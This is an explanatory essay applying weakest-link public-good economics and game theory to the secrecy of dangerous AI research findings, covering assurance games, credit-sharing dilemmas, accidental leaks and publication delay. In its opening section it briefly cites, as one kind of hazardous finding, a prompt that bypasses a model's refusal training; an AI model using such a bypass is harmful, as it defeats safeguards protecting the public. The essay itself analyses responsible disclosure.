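# Withholding dangerous AI research as a weakest-link public good

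## Dangerous findings and the three kinds of public good

Withholding a dangerous finding means choosing not to publish or share it because of the harm it could do. If only one team has the finding, that team can decide for everyone whether it stays secret. Once several teams have it, it stays secret only if all of them withhold it.

Suppose five AI teams independently discover that a cheap round of extra training makes a freely downloadable language model competent at helping with attacks on hospital computer networks. Four of the teams see what the method could do and keep it secret. The fifth posts a paper about it online. Anyone can then use the method, exactly as if all five teams had published it. The four silent teams have given up credit for the discovery, and their silence protected the public only until the paper came out.

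Each of the five teams is a holder, meaning a person or organisation that has the dangerous finding and could disclose it. Secrecy among holders is what economists call a weakest-link public good, a shared benefit whose level equals the smallest individual contribution.

### What makes a finding dangerous

The usual term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom sets aside false information, which can also do harm, but the definition is still very wide and includes even film spoilers. Classifying a finding as an information hazard is therefore not enough reason to withhold it, and Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because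 the information does so much more good than harm.

An AI training method that needs less computing to reach a given ability can be dangerous because it puts that ability within reach of people whom no regulator is watching. Building a leading model has taken large clusters of chips, which governments can find and count. Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that much of AI regulation relies on this fact and that better algorithms undercut it. Kembery cites an estimate that language models' efficiency was doubling about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months.

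A finding can also be a way to elicit a harmful capability that a model already has, such as a prompt that bypasses its refusal training. Using it doesn't require building anything. If people have downloaded the model, its developer cannot recall the copies to fix them.

Models can also help researchers discover attacks. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had told the US government and would not publish their methods. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July the same year, described two attacks found with one of its models, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and one on a cut-down version of the widely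 used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

That difference in treatment fits a rule of thumb from biology. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) proposed that information is highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. They also warned against expecting a sharp division between safe and dangerous information, because much biological knowledge is dual use, meaning that it helps people prepare both defences and attacks, and the degree of hazard depends on who the likely misusers are. A state's hacking unit might well find the five teams' method without help, but a lone extortionist probably would not.

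Two holders can study the same finding and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Because one disclosure is enough to make it public, the more optimistic holder decides for both. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. A simpler starting case is one in which all the holders agree that the finding is dangerous.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Clean air is one, and so is a sea wall for the people who live behind it. Public goods encourage free-riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. A villager who expects the neighbours to pay for the sea wall can stay dry without paying, but if enough villagers think this way, the wall will be lower than they all would have liked.

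This account takes for granted that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they need not, and compared three rules for turning individual contributions into the amount that everybody gets. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the contributions of $n$ people and $G$ for the amount of the good:

- Sum: $G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$
- Minimum, or weakest link: $G = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$
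- Maximum, or best shot: $G = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with the defences of a city. Under the sum rule, the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's combined effort. Under the minimum rule, the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point. Under the maximum rule, the city has several walls and only the highest counts. How much one idle person weakens the defence depends heavily on the rule. If four people contribute 1 each and a fifth contributes nothing, the level of defence is 4 under the sum rule, 0 under the minimum rule and 1 under the maximum rule.

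Hirshleifer illustrated the minimum rule with an island called Anarchia, which has no government and floods easily. In the version in *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on experimental economics, four people own the land and each decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and covers the whole island. If three owners build to three metres and the fourth builds to one, the island is safe only against a rise of one metre, and the top two metres of the other three dykes protect nobody. Adding a metre to the lowest dyke would double the protection of all four owners.

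### Secrecy and publication as one choice

The same arithmetic applies to the five AI teams. Let $d_i$ stand for how much team $i$ discloses, from 0 for nothing at all to 1 for the complete recipe. What the public can learn from the teams is whatever the most talkative of them has released:

$$D = \max(d_1, \dots, d_5)$$

A second full paper adds next to nothing to the first, so publication follows the maximum rule. Now count silence instead of disclosure. Team $i$'s silence is $s_i = 1 - d_i$, and the secrecy that remains is whatever the public has not learned:

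$$S = 1 - D = 1 - \max(d_1, \dots, d_5) = \min(s_1, \dots, s_5)$$

Subtracting every number from 1 turns the largest into the smallest, and the argument needs nothing more. It makes no assumption about what the teams want or how they reason. The paper that gives the world the method is the paper that ends the secret, and whether one describes it as the best shot at publication or the weakest link in secrecy depends only on which of the two one is counting. (Whether five sensible teams would in fact all stay silent is a separate question, which turns on what each of them expects the others to do.)

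Economists have paired the two rules before. Chowdhury et al. (2016) describe firms that fix prices together. The cartel's secrecy depends on its least careful member (the minimum rule), while its detection depends on the best effort among the investigating authorities (the maximum rule). The two rules apply to opposing sides in that contest, whereas with a dangerous finding both apply to the same holders, each of whom makes a single decision.

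*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a spectrum of approaches to disclosure, from full publication to none. Bostrom's typology helps distinguish the options in between. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough to set a capable group to work on it. Bostrom adds attention hazards, where drawing attention to an idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public, and he notes that visible attempts to suppress an idea can have this effect.

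Someone who announces that a dangerous method exists but withholds the details has released the idea and contained the data. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in December 2026. The public now knows that weaknesses exist and that AI models helped find them, but the methods remain private. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, one company's silence about its methods protects the public only as long as the other also stays silent.

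Sharing a finding in confidence also carries a risk under the minimum rule. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of passing some results only to a fixed set of organisations with good information security and suitable ethical norms. These recipients may use the finding well, for instance by repairing the software it threatens. But each recipient who learns the whole finding becomes another holder on whom the secret depends.

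The minimum rule applies to secrecy only when each holder has the whole finding. If a method instead takes five steps and each of five teams has discovered a different one, the public gets a working method only if all five publish, so a single silent team can prevent it. In that case, secrecy follows the maximum rule and publication follows the minimum rule. Real findings often fall between these cases. Lewis and colleagues observe that one piece of a puzzle is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and that the piece hardest to discover carries the greatest hazard. A team that withholds the hardest step may therefore protect the public even after others have published the easy ones, provided that no other team has that step.

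Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, raises an objection to the island story that also applies to secrecy. A worried islander can build a dyke around the whole of their own plot, including the inland side. On Brooks's square island with two owners, this means building along three lengths of ground instead of two, which costs more but keeps the owner dry however low the neighbour's dyke is. Brooks concludes that the island is a poor example of a good that everyone must consume at the lowest level anyone provides.

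Secrecy fits the definition better than the dykes do, because once a finding is public, no holder can keep it secret privately. A holder can sometimes build a private defence against the consequences, like an inner dyke. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to newer cryptographic standards that do not share the weaknesses, and have brought the completion date forward by several years to the first half of 2027. If the methods got out after that, the two companies would be protected, but anybody who had not yet moved would be exposed. Such a defence does not change the level of secrecy, but it reduces the holder's own share of the harm, which could weaken the holder's reasons for keeping quiet. For some other findings, such as a method that helps people to make a new pathogen, it is hard to see what defence a holder could build.

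### Withholding, abstaining and delay

A team can withhold a dangerous result it already has, or it can avoid doing the research in the first place. Bostrom notes that people can reduce an information hazard without suppressing anything, by investing less in discovering certain kinds of information. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) allows for both approaches. It holds that some research creates such great information hazards that nobody should do it, and its example is the work on biological weapons that an international convention prohibits. Other research is worth doing even though part of the result must be shared only with vetted experts and authorities. For instance, a team that built an AI system it believed to be conscious should not generally publish the full technical details, because people who would mistreat such a system could then make their own.

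To the public, a team that abstains from dangerous research looks the same as one that withholds its findings, since neither discloses anything. But a team that withholds still has files and staff who remember what was in them, so a thief or a disgruntled employee can disclose the findings. It can also use what it knows to warn people. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing on the ground that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a team that abstains loses the chance to warn defenders, and the findings may not stay secret anyway.

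Abstaining is also difficult in practice, since a team has to decide before it knows what it would have found. Lewis and colleagues would still like researchers to try, because they think people make better decisions about a hazard in advance than when the result already exists and is about to go to a journal.

Companies also keep results back to protect their business, which is not withholding in this sense. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2018 that when AI researchers held results back, it was usually to protect intellectual property. A trade secret protects the public as well as any other secret while it lasts, but the company loses its commercial reason to keep it once the commercial advantage has gone.

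The same 2018 work considers whether it might sometimes be right to abstain from publishing a finding, or "merely delay" it. Permanent secrecy suits a finding with no foreseeable defence. If a defence is on its way, the finding only needs to stay secret until that defence is in place. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee with named members sign a public log entry for each restriction, stating the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld and the date on which the case will be reviewed. The log is meant to address the worry that safety could otherwise become a cover for selective secrecy. By Bostrom's reasoning, such a log has a drawback, since each entry reveals that something worth hiding exists.

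Delay obeys the minimum rule too. If holder $i$ plans to publish at time $t_i$, the secret lasts until

$$T = \min(t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

If four teams agree to withhold a finding for two years but a fifth waits only three months, the finding stays secret for only three months. Any team that makes the same discovery later could also end the secrecy by publishing. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found could need to stay secret for a long time. American and British authorities aim to complete the move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). On that timetable, secrecy protects the last systems to move only if everyone who knows of the weaknesses, or later discovers them, keeps them secret for about four years.

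## Free-riding when one disclosure ends the secret

Each of the five AI teams that found the hospital attack method must choose whether to publish or withhold it. A team that publishes gains a priority reward $p$, such as credit, a better job or profit. If any team publishes, every team suffers its own share of the harm, $h$. This includes damage to the team itself, such as stricter regulation of its work, and any harm to others that matters to the team.

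With $p$ and $h$ in the same units, a holder can end up with one of three payoffs:

- $0$ if all the holders withhold
- $p - h$ if it publishes
- $-h$ if it withholds and another holder publishes

Suppose for the moment that the holders decide at the same time, without consulting each other, and that every publisher gets the full $p$ no matter how many others publish.

### Two stable outcomes

If $p = 1$, $h = 2$ and the other four teams withhold, the fifth gets 0 by withholding and $1 - 2 = -1$ by publishing, so it withholds. The same is true for each team, so universal silence is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In general, universal silence is an equilibrium when $h \ge p$ for every holder. A single holder with $p > h$ would publish and end the secret.

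Suppose the other four teams publish. The secret is out whatever the fifth team does, so that team publishes, because it gets $-1$ by publishing and $-2$ by withholding. Universal publication is therefore also an equilibrium for any positive $p$, however great the harm. No outcome in which some teams publish and others withhold is stable, because a team that is withholding can gain $p$ by publishing too.

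Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if and only if they are sufficiently sure that the others will. All five teams prefer universal silence, which gives them 0 each, to universal publication, which gives them $-1$ each. They could still all publish if they doubt one another.

The numbers match a textbook example of a weakest-link good that Brooks reproduces. Each of two players can give up 1 to contribute, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. Each then gets 1 overall if both contribute, a lone contributor gets $-1$, and anyone who doesn't contribute gets 0. Adding 1 to every payoff in the two-holder secrecy game gives the same table. Silence is the contribution, the forgone reward is what a player gives up to make it, and the avoided harm is the benefit.

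A team cannot free-ride in this game, because publishing ends the secrecy that the other teams provide. By contrast, a villager who refuses to help with a sea wall can still live behind it. A team might still publish because it values the reward more than the secret, or because it expects somebody else to publish.

No published work seems to set out exactly this game for dangerous findings. *Collective Silence and Individual Voice* (Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese, 2002) comes closest. It considers groups that benefit from silence, such as conspirators, or firms that know of a health risk unknown to the public. Each member weighs what it would gain by talking against its own share of the damage to the group. The paper illustrates the possible games with payoff tables and diagrams, but gives no formula for when each one arises. The conditions in $p$ and $h$ come from applying the economics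 of weakest-link goods to the same comparison.

A researcher about to publish something dangerous may say that somebody else will publish it anyway. In the bad equilibrium this is true because every holder acts on that belief. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recommends that researchers ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In an assurance game, a holder who asks this will decide to stay silent, which is also in the holder's own interest as long as the others stay silent too.

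The bad equilibrium also depends on the second team to publish getting less than the first. If a team that had withheld could publish the day after somebody else and still collect the full $p$, it would lose nothing by waiting. It could keep quiet for as long as the secret lasted and publish once there was nothing left to protect. Parson and colleagues argue similarly that in groups generally, members who distrust each other may rush to speak when the first to speak gain most, and that a group will find it easier to stay silent when its members gain most by speaking last.

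### Sharing the credit

So far every publisher has received the full reward, but simultaneous discoverers more often have to share scientific credit. Suppose that four teams have the finding, that $h = 2$, and that those who publish split a total reward of $p = 3$ equally.

| Other teams that publish | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 - 2 = 1$ | $0$ |
| 1 | $3/2 - 2 = -0.5$ | $-2$ |
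| 2 | $3/3 - 2 = -1$ | $-2$ |
| 3 | $3/4 - 2 = -1.25$ | $-2$ |

Publishing is better in every row. If all four teams reason this way, each ends up with $-1.25$, although they would all have had 0 by keeping quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody defected. (As Parson and colleagues point out, the original story was itself about disclosure. Two prisoners under separate questioning each decide whether to confess.)

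Raising the holders' share of the harm restores the assurance game. With $h = 5$, a lone publisher gets $3 - 5 = -2$ instead of 0, so universal silence is stable. Universal publication is also stable, because each team gets $-4.25$ and would get $-5$ if it alone stayed silent.

With $n$ holders who share the credit, the dilemma arises when

$$\frac{p}{n} < h < p$$

For the four teams, this means any $h$ between 0.75 and 3. Above that range, a lone publisher loses, and the game is an assurance game. Below it, even a quarter of the credit outweighs the harm to each team, so all four gain by publishing together and only outsiders are worse off. The dilemma depends on publishers sharing the credit. If each publisher got the full 3, a harm of 2 would leave all four teams better off than if they had all withheld.

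In the dilemma, a team that publishes exploits the others' restraint, though in a different way from the idle villager. It gets 3 instead of 0.75 because the other three teams have left all the credit unclaimed.

Parson and colleagues expected prisoner's dilemmas to be fairly uncommon in situations of this kind. They thought a dilemma required both large rewards for those who speak alone and some punishment for those who stay silent when most have spoken. Dangerous findings probably meet the second condition more easily than their examples do, because a silent team loses its share of the credit as soon as another team publishes, without anyone having to punish it.

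They also describe a version in which a reward runs out when more people speak. For example, a newspaper might pay for an exclusive story but not for the same story again. If publishing also carries some risk, such as a lawsuit, someone who holds the secret will want to speak only if nobody else does. This is the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. This version changes who publishes and how many do, but one disclosure still ends the secret.

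### The public's share of the harm

Disclosure can also harm people outside the research teams that hold the secret. Let $H$ be society's total loss from disclosure, after subtracting any good that the finding does. For an attack on hospital networks, $H$ is far larger than the harm to the research teams. Suppose $H = 1000$, a team's credit for publishing is $p = 3$, and its own loss from disclosure is $h = 2$. A team that considers only itself publishes because 3 is more than 2, and the other 998 of the loss falls on others.

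This failure has nothing to do with coordination, and it would occur even if only one team had the finding. It arises whenever

$$h < p < H$$

Assuring each team that the others will stay silent cannot fix free-riding. If three of four teams promise to stay silent and keep their word, the fourth can publish and take all the credit.

Ordinary free-riding still occurs here, but the free-riders are outside the game. Hospital patients benefit from the secret, while the holders give up credit to keep it. Patients have no finding to withhold, so they can't contribute directly, as an idle villager could have by carrying stones to the sea wall. Outsiders can contribute only by changing the holders' payoffs, for instance by paying them or passing a law.

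When millions of outsiders also benefit from a secret being kept, its holders will do much less to protect it than would be best for everyone. Varian proves that if all the contributors to a weakest-link good have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can sustain voluntarily is also the best for the group, regardless of its size. Each contributor pays for one extra unit and, if the others match it, gets the full benefit of that unit. This result doesn't carry over to secrets that protect outsiders, because in Varian's model everybody who benefits also contributes.

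The obvious legal remedy is to make those responsible pay for the damage. Varian recommends doing this through a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. He shows that strict liability, which compensates the other parties whatever they did themselves, gives a party that expects full compensation no reason to take care. That is tolerable when one person's effort is enough, but a weakest-link good needs effort from everybody. Varian adds that the negligence standard gives the parties a target to coordinate on. For a secret, the standard could be an agreed date before which no holder may publish.

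### Unequal holders and the shortest delay

Real holders differ in how much they stand to gain and lose. Varian finds that when contributors to a weakest-link good are unequal, the one with the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio determines the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision about a secret, that ratio is $h/p$, and silence is stable only if the lowest ratio in the group is at least 1. If four of the five teams have a ratio of 10 and the fifth has a ratio of 0.9, the fifth will publish. The other four then have no secret to protect and may as well publish too.

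Parson and colleagues give two examples from industry. Silence in these cases helped the firms and harmed the public, but the firms reasoned in the same way as holders of a dangerous finding. In 1997 the Liggett Group, the smallest and financially weakest of the American tobacco companies, agreed with state attorneys-general to release long-secret studies of the harms of cigarettes. In 1975, while manufacturers of aerosol sprays were jointly denying that the propellants known as CFCs damaged the environment, Johnson's Wax announced that it would stop using them. It used CFCs in only two of its dozens of aerosol products, so it gained good publicity at almost no cost, while some competitors used them in nearly everything they sold.

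The same reasoning applies to how long a secret lasts. Suppose that a finding threatens some software and that defenders are working on a repair. The chance that they finish within $T$ months is

$$P(T) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{24}\right)^2$$

for any $T$ up to 24. Three holders each lose 1 unit of credit for every month they plan to wait. They value a successful repair at 48, 24 and 16 units respectively. A holder who values it at $v$ would like to wait until another month of secrecy is worth just what it costs, which works out at

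$$t = 24\left(1 - \frac{12}{v}\right)$$

The three holders therefore prefer delays of 18, 12 and 6 months. The secret lasts only as long as the shortest delay, so the holder who cares least will end it after 6 months at the latest, when there is about a 44% chance that the repair is ready.

The secret could end sooner than all its holders would like. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that under standard assumptions, any common contribution from zero up to the lowest of the members' preferred levels is an equilibrium of a weakest-link game. All members prefer a higher equilibrium to a lower one. If two of three holders plan to publish after three months, the third gains nothing by planning to wait for six. A three-month delay is therefore stable, although all three would prefer six months.

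In his original 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer expected people to settle at the top of this range. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, corrected a diagram in that article. It had drawn a person's preferences as though that person were affected by extra contributions from a more generous neighbour, which make no difference under a strict minimum. He still expected the equilibrium to be the lower of the two people's preferred levels. He also noted that the efficient level is somewhere between the two preferred levels, where one person can gain only at the other's expense.

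The three holders' total payoff is highest with a delay of about 14 months, which gives a roughly 83% chance of repair. But the least concerned holder would get less from that delay than from one of six months, so it will not agree without compensation. If we also count the benefit to the public, and the public values the repair at 1,000 units, the best delay is about 23 months.

Varian offers a reason to expect the top of the range. If contributors act in turn and can see what earlier ones have done, the first can safely contribute as much as the least interested contributor will match. This works for dykes, which are visible and stay in place once built. A team's silence is harder to observe, and the team can still end it at any time by publishing.

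If the holders know how hard it is for each of them to stay silent, only helping the weakest holder can extend the secret. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that when players' costs of contributing are private information, lowering even one player's likely costs benefits everybody. Applied to secrecy, this means that making it easier for any one team to stay silent would help, even if nobody can tell which team is closest to publishing.

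All these results assume that a holder loses the same amount by waiting whether or not it publishes first. If priority matters, the common delay is less likely to hold. Suppose three teams plan to publish after six months and share the credit. A team that publishes a day early gets all the credit and gives up only one day of secrecy. The others can anticipate this and plan to publish a day earlier still, so the delay shrinks, possibly to nothing.

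Erren, Shaw and Morfeld (2016), in *Analyzing the Publish-or-Perish Paradigm with Game Theory*, find a prisoner's dilemma of this kind in ordinary science, where it discourages researchers from waiting until their results are more complete. They suggest an updated form of the *pli cacheté*, a sealed letter that a researcher deposits to establish priority without publishing. If the deposit date settles who was first, a team gains nothing by publishing a day before its competitors. Researchers with a dangerous finding could use the same device, provided the depository keeps the letters secure.

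### Partial secrecy

The rule that the smallest contribution alone sets the outcome may be too strict for secrets. Brooks argues that most of the usual examples of weakest-link goods do not fit it. Wartime convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, although economists often say that a convoy could move only as fast as its slowest ship. In the First World War an army could lose one stretch of a front without the whole front collapsing. A secret may likewise survive a partial leak, or a paper that few people read or believe.

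Hirshleifer suggested a family of rules between the sum and the minimum. Put the contributions in order from smallest to largest, and give the smallest the greatest weight. For two holders with levels of silence $s_1 \le s_2$, one such rule would be

$$S = 0.8\,s_1 + 0.2\,s_2$$

If one team publishes everything and the other publishes nothing, a fifth of the secrecy remains, perhaps because the silent team has working code that the published paper lacks.

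Softening the rule this way can make silence less stable. If $h = 2$, $p = 1.7$ and each publisher gets the full reward, a lone publisher under the strict minimum gains 1.7 and loses 2, so silence is an equilibrium. Under the softer rule, a lone publisher loses only 80% of 2, or 1.6, for a net gain of 0.1. The other team then does better by publishing too, and both end up with $-0.3$. The softer rule turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma because a lone publisher still benefits from the fifth of the secrecy that the other team's silence preserves.

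Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call goods of this kind "weaker-link" and work through examples in which two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. For a secret, 2 units could stand for saying nothing, 1 for revealing the idea but not the details, and 0 for publishing everything. In one example, each player gets 4 if both say nothing. But a player who expects the other to say nothing can get 4.5 by revealing the idea, so mutual silence is not stable. Unless the players randomise, the only stable outcomes have one player contributing 1 unit and the other nothing, for payoffs of 1 and 3. In another example, where the benefit of extra contributions falls more slowly, mutual silence is stable, but so are six other outcomes.

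Cornes and Hartley obtain a more general result by studying softer rules that can be made as close to the strict minimum as one likes. Under standard assumptions, each softer rule has exactly one equilibrium. As the rule approaches the minimum, this equilibrium does not in general approach the best equilibrium under the strict minimum. In one of their examples, each person divides a budget of 24 between the public good and private spending. For one set of preferences, the best equilibrium under the strict minimum is a contribution of 12 each. Under rules very close to the minimum, each person contributes about 8 in a group of two and about 4 in a group of five.

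This happens because softening the rule removes the sharp penalty for contributing slightly less than the others. Under the strict minimum, when everyone contributes equally, a person who cuts their contribution by one unit reduces the public good by a whole unit. Under a rule very close to the minimum, a sufficiently small cut by one of $n$ people reduces the public good by only about $1/n$ as much but saves that person just as much, so everybody has a reason to contribute a little less. Larger groups do not always do worse under softer rules, however. In an example from Arce and Sandler, adding a third player makes outcomes close to full cooperation stable.

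The strict minimum is accurate for a dangerous finding if anyone who publishes it gives a complete and usable account. The softer rules fit better when holders release hints, which can add up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the weaknesses the two companies' models had found prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. ABC News added that these weaknesses were unrelated to another possible attack that Anthropic's models had identified. Each statement slightly narrows the search for anyone trying to find the same weaknesses, but neither reveals a method.

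A rumour can be enough to make a competitor start work. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that others had made a breakthrough. In Ding's model, an AI lab with evidence of a danger decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but a rival may also infer from it that the lab is ahead, and speed up. The most advanced labs in the model have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

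Unlike the game between holders, Ding's game has a single lab, and disclosure can reduce the harm. The lab's motives still matter in a similar way. If the lab warns only to lower the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the expected risk of an accident, even allowing for the rival's reaction. An outside reward for warning can overturn this result, because the lab may then warn when the rival's reaction does more damage than the warning prevents. Likewise, a holder who cares only about $h$ has no reason to publish a harmful finding, however small its share of the harm. It is willing to publish only when $p$ is large enough to outweigh that share.

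## How the number of researchers changes the odds

Universal silence is stable whenever $h \ge p$ for every holder, however many holders there are. In practice, though, a secret becomes harder to keep as more people have it. Even if everyone agrees that the finding is harmful, somebody may leak it by accident, holders may doubt one another or choose badly, and newcomers may discover it for themselves. The risk that holders disagree about the harm also grows with the group.

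### Accidental leaks

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the finding by accident while the secret matters, for instance through a stolen laptop or a misdirected email. If $q$ is this chance and the accidents are independent, the secret survives with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each holder independently has a 2% chance of releasing the research, the probability that all of them withhold it is 0.90 for 5 holders, 0.67 for 20 and 0.13 for 100. For 100 holders to have the same odds as 5, each would have to cut its risk of release from 2% to about 0.1%.

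If the 2% applies to each person who knows the secret, five companies with 20 informed employees each count as 100 holders. The risk also compounds over time. If it is 2% a year per holder and the secret has to last four years, two holders keep it with probability 0.85 and 20 holders with probability 0.20.

The formula overstates the chance of a leak if holders tend to leak together. Two teams that store their files with the same cloud provider may lose them in the same break-in. If each team's total risk is still 2%, that overlap makes it more likely that neither leaks.

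### Doubt

In the assurance game, a holder's best choice depends on $Q$, the chance that all the others stay silent. If every publisher gets the full reward, publishing yields $p - h$ for certain and withholding yields $-(1-Q)h$ on average. Withholding is therefore at least as good when

$$Q \ge \frac{p}{h}$$

If the holder thinks that each of the other $n-1$ holders will independently stay silent with probability $t$, then $Q = t^{\,n-1}$, and the trust it needs in each of them is

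$$t \ge \left(\frac{p}{h}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

When the harm is five times the reward, so that $p/h = 0.2$, and there are two holders, each must believe there is at least a 0.20 chance that the other will stay silent for withholding to be worthwhile. With five holders, the required chance rises to 0.67 for each of the others, and with 100 it rises to 0.98.

Accidental leaks can make this much confidence impossible. If each of the other 99 holders has a 2% chance of leaking by accident, the chance that none leaks is about 0.135, below the 0.2 threshold. A holder who believes that all 99 are sincere therefore still does better by publishing. With these numbers, silence stops being stable at around 80 holders.

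Shared habits can make large groups safer than the formula implies. If all the holders belong to a profession whose members nearly always follow the same rule about such findings, one holder's silence is good evidence that the rest will stay silent too. In the extreme case where they all follow the rule or all break it, $Q$ does not depend on $n$.

The trust formula also describes a randomised equilibrium, in which every holder stays silent with exactly the threshold probability and nobody gains by changing. This makes little sense as a forecast, because it implies that holders would stay silent more often when the reward for publishing was larger. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) notes the same perverse property in the minimum-effort game, the laboratory version of a weakest-link good, in which pay depends on the lowest effort in the group. The formula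 is more useful for checking whether holders trust each other enough.

### Hidden costs and what talking can do

Holders often have good reason to doubt each other, because none of them knows how much the others are giving up. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, an early draft of their work on private costs, analyse this problem for weakest-link goods in general. Applied to secrecy, each holder $i$ chooses what share $g_i$ of the longest useful delay it will wait, from 0 to 1. The secret lasts for the smallest share, $G$. In their main example, the holder's payoff is

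$$G - \tfrac{1}{2}G^2 - c_i g_i$$

where $c_i$ is its cost of waiting, which only it knows. A holder who was sure that the others would match it would choose $1 - c_i$. In the best equilibrium it chooses less:

$$g_i = 1 - \frac{c_i}{H(c_i)}$$

Here $H(c_i)$ is the probability that all the others have lower costs than holder $i$. The holder shortens its delay because part of that delay is wasted if someone else has a higher cost and publishes sooner. As long as $c/H(c)$ rises with $c$, the expected length of the secret is $1 - n\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost.

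Suppose that the average cost is 0.04, with most holders finding silence almost free and a few finding it very expensive. (The chance that a holder's cost is below $c$ is $c^{1/24}$.) The expected delay, as a share of the longest useful one, is then:

| Holders | Without communication | After sharing exact costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.49 |

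Communication helps large groups most. Barbieri and Malueg add a stage in which the players exchange free, non-binding messages before they choose. If players can state their exact costs, then in one equilibrium they all tell the truth and contribute the amount that the player with the highest cost prefers. Players gain nothing by lying, because exaggerating a cost either changes nothing or makes the delay shorter than the player wants, and understating it can only make the delay too long for that player.

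Vaguer messages fail because nobody can believe them. If players can say only whether their costs are likely to be low or high, each will say "low" to encourage the others to contribute more. Barbieri and Malueg repeat in the published version that talk may be useless if the language is too limited. An AI lab that tells its competitors it takes secrecy seriously has therefore told them very little. It would tell them more by saying that its research grant will lapse unless it publishes by March.

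That kind of honesty is risky if whoever publishes first gets more of the credit, because a competitor who learns about the March deadline might publish in February. The model does not account for this advantage of publishing first.

### Choosing between silence and publication

Even if holders know each other's payoffs exactly, everyone staying silent and everyone publishing can both be stable outcomes. Economists sometimes choose between such equilibria with a potential function, a single formula for the whole group. When one player switches strategy, its value changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Robert Rosenthal first used one in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996.

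For the secrecy game, let $s_i$ be 1 if holder $i$ withholds and 0 if it publishes. A potential function is

$$V = h \min(s_1, \dots, s_n) - p\,(s_1 + \dots + s_n)$$

If everyone is silent and one holder publishes, both $V$ and that holder's payoff change by $p - h$. If somebody has already published, another holder who publishes raises both $V$ and its own payoff by $p$.

When everyone withholds, $V = h - np$, and when everyone publishes, $V = 0$. Silence therefore has the higher potential only if

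$$h > np$$

This is Goeree and Holt's condition for the minimum-effort game, with $p/h$ as the cost of effort. The $n$ comes from adding up the losses and gains as the holders switch from silence to publication one at a time. The first to publish loses $h - p$, and each of the other $n - 1$ then gains $p$. Silence has the higher potential if the first holder's loss exceeds the sum of the later gains.

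For the five AI teams with $p = 1$ and $h = 2$, silence is stable, but publication has the higher potential. Silence would have the higher potential only if the harm to each team exceeded 5, or 100 if there were 100 teams.

*Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) offers a reason why holders who care only about their own payoffs should end up at the outcome with the highest potential. In its model, players usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and the more a mistake would reduce their payoff, the less often they make it. Players can choose any level of effort within a range, and the model has only one equilibrium, in which effort falls as the cost of effort or the number of players rises. As mistakes become very rare, behaviour approaches the outcome with the highest potential.

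In terms of secrecy, suppose each holder chooses a delay $s$ between 0 and 1, that $f(s)$ is the density of these choices, and that $F(s)$ is the chance of a delay shorter than $s$. If $\mu$ measures the amount of noise in people's decisions, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\mu f'(s) = f(s)\left[h\,(1 - F(s))^{n-1} - p\right]$$

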